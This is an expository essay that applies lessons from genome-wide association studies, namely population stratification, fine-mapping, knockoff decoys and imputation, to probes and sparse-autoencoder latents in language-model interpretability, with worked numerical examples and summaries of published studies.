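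Careful recruitment reduces the need for correction. In *Population Substructure and Control Selection in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2008) swapped the control groups of a prostate cancer study and a breast cancer study. This raised λ from 1.025 to 1.090 for prostate cancer and from 1.005 to 1.062 for breast cancer. Correcting for a few components lowered it to 1.032 and 1.006, respectively.

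A mixed model uses the relatedness between every pair of people instead of a few components. It describes person i's trait as

yᵢ = βxᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies of the allele, β is its effect, uᵢ is the contribution of the rest of the person's genome, and eᵢ is independent noise. The model assumes that the covariance between uᵢ and uⱼ is proportional to how closely i and j are related. This accounts for similar traits among relatives, so the model doesn't treat each relative as separate evidence about the SNP. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) note in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* that uᵢ also absorbs mild environmental differences between groups.

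### Selection for height in Europe

Berg and colleagues re-examined what had seemed the clearest human example of selection acting on many genes at once. Starting in 2012, several studies had concluded that natural selection helped make northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. These studies relied on polygenic scores, which sum a person's allele counts, each weighted by the SNP's estimated effect on the trait. Average height scores rose from south to north more steeply than drift could explain. Most of the estimated effects came from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies, each corrected with principal components, covering about 253,000 people in total.

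Berg and colleagues found no north–south gradient when they used effects estimated from UK Biobank instead. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (*Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, 2019) independently reached a similar conclusion. They also repeated a test of whether alleles that increase height have recently become more common in Britain. With GIANT's estimates, the evidence for a recent increase was stronger at SNPs more strongly associated with height. The correlation was only 0.078 but had a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵. With UK Biobank's estimates, the correlation was close to zero.

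The two sets of estimates were otherwise very similar, with a genetic correlation of 0.94. Small errors caused the difference because they all pointed in the same direction. Suppose stratification biases each SNP's estimated effect by a tenth of its standard error, always in favour of the allele that is more common in the north. Nobody could detect this bias at a single SNP. But in a score with 1,700 SNPs, the biases add up to 170 standard errors, while the random errors partly cancel and typically total about 41. Edwards's weak markers add up to a reliable classification in the same way.

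A comparison of siblings had seemed to confirm the selection, but a computing error had left its published estimates confounded by population structure. The corrected estimates showed no gradient.

Overcorrecting for population structure could also have removed a real signal from UK Biobank. To check, Berg and colleagues analysed its participants of British ancestry without any correction and still found no trend in recent allele frequencies. They concluded that UK Biobank gave cleaner results mainly because these participants have fairly similar ancestry. Sohail and colleagues found that the bias returned when they included participants of all ancestries and left out the correction.

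Some evidence of selection remains at the SNPs most strongly associated with height, so selection may still have affected height. But the claim that it shaped thousands of more weakly associated SNPs has lost most of its support.

### Structure that components miss

Principal components capture old, broad differences better than recent, local ones. Shemirani, Belbin and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, simulated 16 neighbouring populations on a square grid, with little migration between them. The first 25 components explained less than half the variance in where people came from. When the researchers instead computed components from a network linking people who shared long stretches of DNA inherited from a common ancestor, eight components explained more than 90%.

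Birthplace is a useful test of a correction because genes don't determine where someone is born. When Shemirani and colleagues corrected for structure in UK Biobank with ordinary components, genetic differences still seemed to explain 68% of the variance in how far east people were born. With the network components, the figure was 4%.

Hanson, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating confounding in rare variant genome wide association studies*, tested rare variants for association with how far north people were born, using 279,390 participants:

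| Correction | λ |
|---|---|
| None | 6.69 |
| 10 components from common variants | 1.57 |
| 10 components from rare variants | 1.31 |
| 40 components from common variants and 30 from rare ones | 1.22 |
| 30 components from shared haplotypes | 1.01 |

Even with the haplotype components, a few rare variants concentrated in small areas were still strongly associated with birthplace. λ depends on the median, so it can look perfect even when some individual results are badly wrong.

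Hanson and colleagues also re-estimated 1,939 published associations between rare variants and traits by comparing siblings. The new estimates agreed well with the old ones overall, but for height they were only about 71% as large. Hanson and colleagues suspect this is mainly because people tend to choose partners of similar height, a pattern that would not show up on a map of ancestry.

### A latent and a label

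*Harnessing population diversity* retells the chopsticks story for neuroscientists, whose studies of human brains now include large, varied populations. Neither it nor the geneticists above discuss artificial networks, so applying the idea to latents is an inference.

Suppose a researcher wants to find latents that detect complaints, and collects 1,000 forum posts and 1,000 news articles. Of the posts, 80% are complaints, compared with 20% of the articles. One latent responds to informal spelling. It fires on 60% of the posts and 10% of the articles, whether or not they are complaints:

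| | Fires on complaints | Fires on other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| News articles | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

In the pooled data, the latent has a correlation of 0.31 with the label and a test statistic of 198, far above the threshold of 30 for a genome-wide study. Yet the latent does not help predict whether a particular post or article is a complaint.

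If the researcher knows each text's source, they can correct for it by subtracting each source's average from both the latent and the label, which leaves a correlation of exactly zero. Genomic control would be less useful. Dividing the statistic by a λ of 1.43, the value in Price and colleagues' lactase study, would still leave 138. Only a λ above 50 would make the association insignificant at the 5% level, and a λ that large would also hide most real associations.

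Correcting for principal components is riskier with activations than with genomes. A disease is usually only weakly associated with each of many SNPs, so it hardly affects the leading genetic components. But a network might represent complaints strongly enough to produce a leading component, and correcting for that component would remove the property the researcher was looking for. A mixed model that used similarity between activations in place of relatedness between people could remove it too.

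A probe that used only the informal-spelling latent would look moderately successful on the pooled data. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one (counting ties as half), would be 0.65 there and 0.5 within either source. Guessing also gives 0.5. If a new dataset had complaints in 20% of its posts and 80% of its articles, the AUC would be 0.35, worse than guessing.

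### Probes that learn the dataset

Real probes show a similar pattern. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to recognise malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could often get the answer right by recognising the dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 for test prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 for prompts from a dataset the probe had never seen. On the smallest of the four models tested, the AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

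A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from SAE latents 96.6% of the time. Fomin also looked for latents whose usefulness depended on a single dataset, by removing each dataset in turn, retraining the probe, and comparing each latent's new weight with its original. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight after at least one of these removals. The informal-spelling latent would fail this test, since its weight would drop to zero if either source were removed.

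Fomin doesn't claim that such latents caused the fall in performance, because removing all 14 barely changed the AUC. Other latents may have carried the same information. Some of the fall may also be unrelated to confounding, since an unseen dataset can contain new kinds of attack.

Probes for truthfulness can do worse than chance on new kinds of data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. But a probe trained on "expectation-inverted" lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on five other kinds of true and false statements. An AUC that far below 0.5 suggests that the probe relied on something whose relation to truth was reversed in the new data. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the activations also contained a more general signal.

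### Control tasks, balanced data and removed directions

A control task tests whether a probe is powerful enough to memorise arbitrary answers. The researcher assigns random labels to words or texts, trains the same type of probe on them, and compares its score with the score on the real task. This doesn't detect stratification. In the complaints example, a probe that had learned to tell posts from articles would fail on random labels and succeed on the real ones, just as a probe that detects complaints would. Trying to predict the source from the activations, as Fomin did, is a better check and closer to the geneticists' use of birthplace. But it shows only that a probe can read the source from the activations, and the complaints probe may not rely on that information.

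Test sets are more informative when the suspected confounder is negatively correlated with truth. A supposed truth probe might be measuring likelihood, so *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) builds a test set in which the model assigns true statements lower probability than false ones. It does the same for agreement with the beliefs of a character the model is playing and for compliance with instructions.

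Balancing the training data can prevent some confounding. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, wanted to detect wrong answers without relying on cues such as length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to tell whether that word was accurate. Each answer appeared equally often with an accurate and an inaccurate word, so its length alone couldn't predict the label.

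The experiments used three small models, with one set of trivia questions for training and two others for testing. The balanced probes beat conventional ones in five of the six tests on new questions. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 on one set and from 0.54 to 0.65 on the other. On the original questions, the balanced probes did slightly worse for Gemma and clearly worse for Llama, as we would expect if the conventional probes relied on cues specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe read activations from different tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

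The balancing also doesn't prevent a probe from combining answer length with the added word. If short answers are more often correct, a probe could classify "True" after a short answer as accurate. Bhandari and colleagues' probes were non-linear, so they could have learned this combination.

Removing directions from the activations has been less successful. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, average performance on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Results varied widely, with a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another. Apparently, some directions that identify the dataset also help identify attacks. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried came close to closing the gap. One of them was class balancing, but reweighting can't balance a dataset in which every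 prompt is malicious.

Fomin chose those directions for their ability to predict the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one removed the leading principal components. Bhandari and colleagues tried the opposite, keeping only the leading directions of Gemma's activations and retraining the probe:

| Directions kept | AUC, original questions | AUC, new questions (HaluEval) | AUC, obscure topics (PopQA) |
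|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.68 | Not significant |

With 16 directions, the probe still worked fairly well on the original questions but had no significant success on obscure topics. Some of the signal that transfers best therefore lies in directions with little variance. This is a reason to keep those directions, but this doesn't imply that removing the high-variance ones would help.

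### Polygenic scores in other populations

Like a linear probe, a polygenic score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Polygenic scores lose accuracy when applied to new groups. According to *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*, a 2026 review, scores developed in Europeans lose about 80% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry. Across 52 traits, *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* found that 24% of predictive power remained for African ancestry, 37% for East Asian and 51% for South Asian.

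Polygenic scores lose accuracy in other populations partly because most SNPs in a score have no effect themselves and merely tend to accompany a variant that does. Stratification isn't the main reason. A SNP that has a correlation of 0.9 with the causal variant in Europeans captures 81% of that variant's contribution to the trait, but only 9% in a population where the correlation is 0.3. Differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency accounted for 82% of the loss of accuracy in African ancestries, 34% in East Asian ones and 25% in South Asian ones. The causal effects themselves seem to differ less between populations (Hu, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*).

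Scores based on comparisons within families transferred slightly better for some traits, such as body mass index in people of African ancestry. These comparisons largely remove stratification, so stratification may have contributed to the loss of accuracy for those traits.

A probe could fail on new text because it learned to recognise the source, or because it relies on a latent that accompanies the property in one kind of text but not in another, even within a single source. Correcting for the source would help only with the first problem. Training on more varied text could help with both, as it did for the truthfulness probes.

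Geneticists can measure how genetically distant a person is from the people used to build a polygenic score. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, average accuracy for smoking fell steadily as genetic distance from a European sample increased, with a correlation of −0.96. For scores from an African sample, the correlation was only −0.33. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* found that distance only weakly predicted a score's accuracy for an individual, and that socioeconomic measures predicted it about as well. For some immunity-related traits, accuracy was already near zero at intermediate distances. A measure of distance between texts might therefore give a rough warning about a probe, but it would have to be tested separately for each property.

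The bias that confounding causes in polygenic scores depends on the population structure of both the sample used to estimate the effects and the sample being scored, as Blanc and Berg (2024) explain in *Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding*. Similarly, a probe that detects informal spelling would create a false difference between posts and news articles, but not between two sets of news articles with equally formal spelling.

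### What a correction removes

Any correction for group membership discards the differences between groups, including real ones. In the complaints example, subtracting the source averages removes 36% of the variance in the label. If another latent really did detect complaints, equally well in posts and articles, the 2,000 texts would provide only as much evidence as 1,280 texts from balanced sources. The loss grows quickly as the sources become more uneven:

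| Complaints in posts and articles | Label variance left | Equivalent number of balanced texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 100% | 2,000 |
| 80% and 20% | 64% | 1,280 |
| 95% and 5% | 19% | 380 |
| 100% and 0% | 0% | 0 |

Price and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which half the cases came from a population with no controls. Correcting for components cut the chance of detecting a real effect from 51% to 27%. Leaving out those 250 cases would have had the same result, because the study had no controls from their population to compare them with.

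No correction can help in the case shown in the table's last row. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes such a case, in which a truth probe's training data made the truth indistinguishable from the answer that the instructions prescribed. Testing the probe on more data of the same kind couldn't reveal the problem. Training on mixed contexts, where the two could be distinguished, gave a probe with an AUC of 1.000 in one model's final layer, but this required more training data and labelled examples of the alternative.

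A correction can also remove real signal when there is nothing to correct. Shemirani and colleagues simulated a trait that depended only on genes and chance. Adjusting for ordinary components reduced its estimated heritability from 0.43 to 0.36, while adjusting for their network components left it almost unchanged at 0.42. Price and colleagues got nearly identical results with one component and with ten, but in an example from Yu and colleagues, adjusting for one unnecessary component substantially reduced power. Yu and colleagues therefore keep a component only if it lowers λ more than a randomly shuffled copy of it does. An interpretability researcher could apply the same rule to components of activations if most latents are unrelated to the label.

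Balanced data can make a correction unnecessary. Interpretability researchers can often create it by writing pairs of prompts intended to differ only in the property of interest, much as geneticists compare siblings. Siblings inherit their alleles at random, so comparing them is fair on average even for differences nobody has thought of. Prompt pairs lack this randomization, and rewriting a complaint as a neutral remark may also change its length and tone.

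## From correlated markers to causal ones

Correcting for population structure removes associations that come from ancestry, but not those that come from linkage. A SNP may be associated with a disease only because people tend to inherit it together with another SNP that affects the disease. Similarly, a latent may be associated with a model's behavior only because it tends to fire together with another latent that affects the behavior.

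### Why neighbours look causal

Suppose a SNP affects a trait and explains 0.1% of its variance. In a study of 100,000 people, its chi-square statistic should be about 100. A neighbouring SNP with no effect of its own gets roughly r² times as much, where r² measures the linkage disequilibrium between the two:

| r² with the causal SNP | 100,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the causal SNP itself) | 100 | 1,000 |
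| 0.8 | 80 | 800 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 50 |

The usual threshold is about 30, so larger studies find more and more SNPs that merely accompany a causal one.

The SNP with the highest statistic may not be the causal one. If a neighbour has a correlation of 0.99 with the causal SNP, it will have the higher statistic in about 24% of studies with 100,000 people. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) note in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* that typical studies contain many pairs of variants with correlations above 0.99, and some that match exactly.

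A stricter test is whether a SNP still helps predict the trait once all the other SNPs are known. Geneticists test this mainly with fine-mapping and knockoffs.

### Fine-mapping with SuSiE

Fine-mapping narrows an associated region to the SNPs most likely to be causal. Wang and colleagues introduced SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), a method that assumes a region contains a few effects and that each comes from exactly one SNP.

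Take a region with one effect and three SNPs, of which the first two are nearly identical. If each SNP was equally likely to be causal beforehand, and the effect could have been almost any size, the probability that a SNP is causal is roughly proportional to exp(χ²/2):

| SNP | χ² | Relative weight | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 1 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 39.8 | 0.905 | 47.5% |
| 3 | 21.0 | 0.00007 | 0.004% |

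SNP 3 would look promising on its own, but SNPs 1 and 2 explain the data far better. To form a 95% credible set, SuSiE ranks the SNPs by probability and adds them until the total passes 95%. The set here contains SNPs 1 and 2, so one of them is probably causal, but the data can't show which.

With several effects, SuSiE works as follows:

1. Choose a maximum number of effects, often ten.
2. Subtract the current estimates of all the effects but one from the trait.
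3. Test every SNP against what is left, and convert the results into probabilities that sum to one.
4. Do the same for each of the other effects, and keep cycling through them until the estimates settle.
5. Form a credible set for each effect.
6. Discard any set in which some pair of SNPs has a correlation below 0.5, ignoring the sign.

The last step removes effects that don't exist. If a region has three effects and the researcher allows ten, the seven extra effects spread their probability over many unrelated SNPs.

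Wang and colleagues give an example with four SNPs, in which 1 and 2 are identical, 3 and 4 are identical, and the causal ones are 1 and 4. All four have an inclusion probability of about 50%. The credible sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} show that there is one effect in each pair, which the probabilities alone don't. Standard regression methods do badly here. The lasso, which penalises the total size of the coefficients, selects one combination of SNPs without indicating that others fit equally well. The elastic net, a related method, selects all four.

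A SNP outside every credible set may still have an effect too small to detect. SuSiE also works best when there are few detectable effects, so it might suit a label that depends on a handful of latents better than one like sentiment, to which hundreds might contribute.

### Many tests and false discoveries

Testing many variables produces false positives. If a researcher tests 32,768 latents that have nothing to do with a label, about 1,638 will have a p-value below 5% by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For a million SNPs, this gives 5 × 10⁻⁸, the usual threshold in genetics. The correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, but it misses many weak effects.

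A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected variables that are false positives. At a target of 10%, a researcher who selects 100 variables should expect about ten false positives.

Linkage makes the false discovery rate hard to control with ordinary tests. Suppose a study selects a causal SNP, 89 of its neighbours, and ten SNPs from elsewhere that are unrelated to the trait. Those ten are only 10% of the selected SNPs, but geneticists count neighbouring SNPs as a single finding, so ten of the eleven findings are false.

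### Decoy variables

The knockoff method of Candès and colleagues controls the false discovery rate by giving each variable a decoy. First, the decoys must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real variables contain, which is guaranteed if the researcher makes them without looking at the outcome. Second, swapping any of the variables with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all variables and decoys unchanged, so the decoy of SNP 2 has the same correlation with SNP 1 as SNP 2 does.

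The rest of the procedure is simple:

1. Predict the outcome from the real variables and the decoys together, treating both alike.
2. For each variable, subtract the size of its decoy's coefficient from the size of its own. Call the difference W.
3. For a cutoff t, count the variables with W ≥ t and those with W ≤ −t.
4. Select all variables with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

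where q is the target false discovery rate.

If SNP 1 is causal and SNP 2 is only its neighbour, SNP 1 should outperform its own decoy and so have a positive W. SNP 2 and its decoy are equally good substitutes for SNP 1, so W for SNP 2 is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

An exact copy of each variable would satisfy both conditions but be useless, because no variable could score higher than its decoy. Strong correlations between variables force the decoys to be close to exact copies. If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.99, and each decoy is equally correlated with its original, that correlation must be at least 0.98. The method may therefore select neither of two nearly identical SNPs, even when it is certain that one of them is causal.

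### Decoy genotypes

Making decoys requires a model of how the variables are distributed. *Gene Hunting with Knockoffs for Hidden Markov Models* (Sesia, Sabatti and Candès, 2017) used a standard genetic model in which each chromosome is a mosaic of stretches from a few common haplotype patterns, or motifs (12 in this paper). The chromosome usually keeps the same motif from one SNP to the next, but is more likely to switch where recombination is frequent. Each motif has its own allele frequency at each SNP.

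The method makes a decoy in three steps:

1. Draw a plausible sequence of motifs for the person's two chromosomes, given their genotypes.
2. Draw a decoy sequence of motifs, one SNP at a time. Each decoy motif has to fit the real motifs on either side and the decoy motif before it.
3. Draw alleles from the decoy motifs.

Suppose two motifs, A and B, are equally common, and neighbouring SNPs on a chromosome share a motif 90% of the time. If the second SNP has motif A, the first SNP's decoy gets A with probability 0.9, whatever motif the first SNP has.

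To test the method, Sesia and colleagues took real genotypes and simulated a disease with known causes. They set a target of 10% for the false discovery rate, which averaged between 4% and 11%, depending on the strength of the effects. They then analysed 1,917 people with Crohn's disease and 2,996 without it, after grouping 377,749 SNPs into 71,145 clusters. They repeated the analysis 100 times because the decoys are random and the number of discoveries varies. The method made 22.8 discoveries on average, compared with 18 for decoys based on a bell curve and nine in the original study. Larger studies have confirmed several of the additional discoveries, but nobody knows how many of the rest are real.

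Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome*, addressed the problem of nearly identical SNPs by testing whole stretches of the genome. Their method, KnockoffZoom, repeats the test with shorter and shorter stretches. These are its discoveries among 350,000 British participants in UK Biobank:

| Trait | Stretches of about 226,000 letters | About 42,000 letters | Single SNPs |
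|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3,284 | 823 | 173 |
| Platelet count | 1,460 | 408 | 143 |
| Body mass index | 1,804 | 60 | 15 |

They also analysed only 30,000 people and checked whether the discoveries lay near a SNP that was strongly associated with the trait in a study of 459,000:

| Method | Height: discoveries | Not confirmed | Platelets: discoveries | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnockoffZoom, 10% target | 121 | 6.6% | 81 | 6.2% |
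| Ordinary tests, threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 54 | 0% | 47 | 0% |
| Ordinary tests, 10% false discovery target | 714 | 28.4% | 272 | 33.8% |

The last row shows the effect of counting neighbours separately. The check is fairly lenient, because both studies used UK Biobank and confirmation required only a nearby association, not a causal SNP.

Haplotype models require a lot of computation, so some geneticists now use decoys that match only the means and correlations of the SNPs. Chu, He and Sabatti (2026), in *It's a wrap*, found that such decoys kept the false discovery rate under control in simulations based on five UK Biobank populations. On 26 traits, tests using the decoys yielded an average of 19 more separate discoveries than ordinary tests, in under 15 minutes per trait. Approximate decoys can therefore work well, at least for common SNPs.

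Neither kind of decoy can identify a causal variant that nobody measured. Without that variant in the data, its neighbours add information about the trait, so the method may correctly select them even though none is causal. The same would happen if an SAE had no latent for a relevant feature but had several for related ones.

### Knockoffs on SAE latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to latents, citing the similar problem of multiple testing in genomics. The experiment used an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, made a decoy for each from a Gaussian model, and predicted the labels with a penalised logistic regression.

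With a target of 10%, the procedure selected 129 latents, all with W of at least 0.158. If n latents have a W of −0.158 or below, the selection rule requires (1 + n)/129 to be at most 0.1, so n is at most 11. To select any variables at a 10% target, the procedure must select at least ten, even when no W is negative. This may be why KnockoffZoom found no associations for glaucoma, where ordinary tests found five.

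Of the 512 values of W, 332 were positive. By chance, at most about half would be positive, so some of the latents probably carry information about sentiment. The 10% figure is less certain because it depends on the decoys.

Latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, but the bell-curve recipe adds random noise to every entry. Where a latent is off, its decoy has a small positive or negative value instead of zero. Swapping the two would visibly change the table, which violates the second condition. Enkhbayar calls the bell-curve model an approximation in the abstract, but says elsewhere in the paper that the method doesn't assume normality.

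This may not matter much, since *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to comments on the haplotype method, describes knockoffs as typically quite robust to errors in the model. But the evidence comes from genotypes, which take only three values and have no long tail. A haplotype model wouldn't help, because latents have no order along a chromosome. The best check would be to keep the real latents, simulate labels that depend on a known few, and count the false selections, as Sesia and colleagues did with genotypes.

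The procedure selects latents because their W is high, so some gap between them and the rest is inevitable. Enkhbayar reports that the average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, which is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Taking the top quarter of values from a normal distribution centred on zero would give a ratio of about 2.

The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% comes from the sentences used to train it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether this classifier used only the 129 selected latents or all 512 and their decoys. The difference is important, because a classifier with enough inputs can fit random labels. With 4,096 sentences, an ordinary linear fit to 1,024 columns of random numbers would get about 72% of its training labels right, compared with 57% for 129 columns. (A penalty would lower both figures.)

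Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because a latent can be relevant without being selected. Its effect may be too weak to detect, or another latent may carry the same information. If an SAE splits a sentiment feature into two nearly identical latents, neither adds much information beyond the other, and the procedure may reject both. The 512 latents are also only 1.6% of the dictionary, and choosing them by average strength favours common features over rare ones.

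Enkhbayar also interprets the latents with the most negative W as misleading for the task. But under the method's assumptions, irrelevant latents have negative values half the time, so these may be due to chance. Enkhbayar used a single random seed, and repeating the analysis with new decoys would show which results are stable.

Even a perfect selection would show only that a latent helps predict, given the other latents, whether people labelled a review as positive. This is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests. Enkhbayar acknowledges that it wouldn't show that Pythia uses the latent.

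### Testing latents by intervention

Geneticists rely on statistical methods partly because they can rarely experiment on people, but interpretability researchers can change a latent and see how the output responds.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this systematically with SAEs throughout Pythia-70M. One of their tasks was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They ran the model on pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and scored how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". The indirect effect of a latent is

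(score for "The teacher" with the latent set to its value for "The teachers") − (score for "The teacher")

Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each latent, so Marks and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the change in the latent by the average slope of the score at ten points between the old value and the new one. A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for many latents at once.

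They then kept the latents with the largest effects and the connections between them, and called the result a sparse feature circuit. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Circuits with fewer than 100 components preserved most of the performance, whereas preserving half took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favours the circuits, because some of their components are SAE reconstruction errors, and each error is a vector instead of a single number. Removing the errors from the model's main pathway severely damaged performance.

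Smaller circuits are easier to read but explain less. A circuit with 86 components preserved 21% of the performance on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Some of its latents detected whether the main subject was singular or plural, some detected the start of the intervening clause, and some promoted the matching verb form.

### Removing a confounder by hand

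Marks and colleagues also used circuits to correct a confounded classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly and no statistical correction could separate gender from profession. A knockoff test would probably have selected many gender latents, because they help predict the label.

The classifier's circuit contained 67 latents. The researchers read examples of the text that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, and ablated them. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

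| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The ablated classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, without any new labels. The researchers instead relied on their own judgement that gender shouldn't determine someone's profession. The same approach failed with neurons, because almost none of them were interpretable enough to judge.

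An intervention shows what a network uses, which may differ from what causes the outcome in the world. In *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict schizophrenia from 290,522 SNPs. In one method, they changed a SNP in the input and measured how the prediction changed. Networks trained from different random seeds picked out different SNPs that were in strong linkage disequilibrium with one another, so the researchers treated SNPs with an r² above 0.5 as one signal. Each network may have used the SNPs it picked out, but those SNPs don't necessarily cause schizophrenia.

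### What statistical selection still adds

Enkhbayar argues that interventions also need a correction for multiple testing, which is partly right. Repeating an ablation on the same prompt gives the same result, but the choice of prompts introduces chance. If a researcher ablates thousands of latents on 20 prompts and keeps those with the largest average effects, some will be selected because of peculiarities of those prompts. Marks and colleagues guarded against this by testing their circuits on new examples.

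Statistical selection can also suggest which latents to ablate together, since a credible set would group latents that carry the same information.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network uses a latent. A monitor for malicious prompts, for example, only needs latents that reliably indicate malice. Knockoffs are better than ablation for finding these latents, provided that simulations confirm the decoys work and the training data don't confound malice with the source of the prompt.

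## Imputation: predicting what was not measured

Fine-mapping and knockoffs can't identify a causal variant that is missing from the data. Most studies lack many variants because they use arrays, which test several hundred thousand preselected SNPs and cost much less than whole-genome sequencing. Imputation predicts the missing variants by comparing each person with a reference panel, a set of people with fully sequenced genomes. It works because neighbouring variants are correlated, which is called linkage disequilibrium.

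### The copying model

*Modeling Linkage Disequilibrium and Identifying Recombination Hotspots Using Single-Nucleotide Polymorphism Data* (Li and Stephens, 2003) introduced the model that most imputation programs now use, although Li and Stephens developed it to estimate recombination rates. Researchers can rarely calculate the exact probability of a sample of chromosomes (Jin and Terhorst, 2023, *The solution surface of the Li-Stephens haplotype copying model*), because it depends on every family history that could have produced the sample. Li and Stephens approximated this probability by treating each chromosome as a mosaic of pieces copied from the others.

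Theirs is a hidden Markov model. The observations are the alleles along a chromosome, and the hidden state at each SNP is the reference haplotype that the chromosome is copying there. Each state depends only on the previous one. With k reference haplotypes, the model generates a new chromosome as follows:

1. At the first SNP, pick one of the k haplotypes at random.
2. Copy its allele, but with a small probability write down the other allele instead. This is a mismatch.
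3. Move to the next SNP. Keep copying the same haplotype with probability e^(−ρd/k), where d is the distance between the SNPs. Otherwise, pick again at random from all k haplotypes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the chromosome.

Mismatches represent mutation, and switches represent recombination. The rate ρ is 4Nc, where N is the population size and c is the chance of recombination per letter of DNA. If N is 10,000 and c is one in 100 million, the average stretch copied before a new draw is 250,000 letters with 100 reference haplotypes and 2.5 million with 1,000. A larger panel is more likely to include a close relative, and close relatives share longer stretches. With 100 haplotypes, the mismatch formula gives about one mismatch per thousand SNPs.

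When a chromosome stops matching the haplotype it has been copying, either a switch or a mismatch could explain it. If a switch has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a mismatch 1 in 100, one switch is as unlikely as two mismatches. *A Pandemic-Scale Ancestral Recombination Graph for SARS-CoV-2*, which applies the model to coronavirus genomes, interprets the ratio of the two probabilities in much the same way.

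### Filling in a missing variant

Suppose a target chromosome has a 1 at the first and third of three SNPs, the second was not measured, and the panel contains the haplotypes 111, 111, 101 and 000. Without switches or mismatches, the target must be a copy of one of the first three haplotypes, and each is equally likely. Two of them have a 1 in the middle, so the missing variant is 1 with probability 2/3. The allele's frequency in the whole panel would give 1/2.

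Allowing switches makes little difference here. With a 10% chance of redrawing the copied haplotype between neighbouring SNPs, the probability of a 1 at the middle SNP becomes 66.5%. Switches matter more when no single haplotype fits. If the target is 1, unknown, 0, it must have switched to 000 either before or after the middle SNP, and the probability of a 1 there falls to 34%.

A real program adds up the probabilities of all the copying paths that give the missing variant a particular allele, as *Evaluation of vicinity-based hidden Markov models for genotype imputation* describes. Even three SNPs and four haplotypes have 64 paths, but the program doesn't need to list them. At each SNP j, it stores one number for each haplotype x, αⱼ(x), which is the probability of seeing the alleles so far and of now copying x. The next number is

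αⱼ₊₁(x) = m(x) × (s αⱼ(x) + (1 − s) ᾱⱼ)

Here s is the probability of not picking again, ᾱⱼ is the average of αⱼ over all haplotypes, and m(x) is the probability of the observed allele if the target is copying x. At an unmeasured SNP, m(x) is 1. The program calculates ᾱⱼ once per SNP, so the work is proportional to the number of SNPs times the number of haplotypes. A second pass from the other end adds the information from later SNPs.

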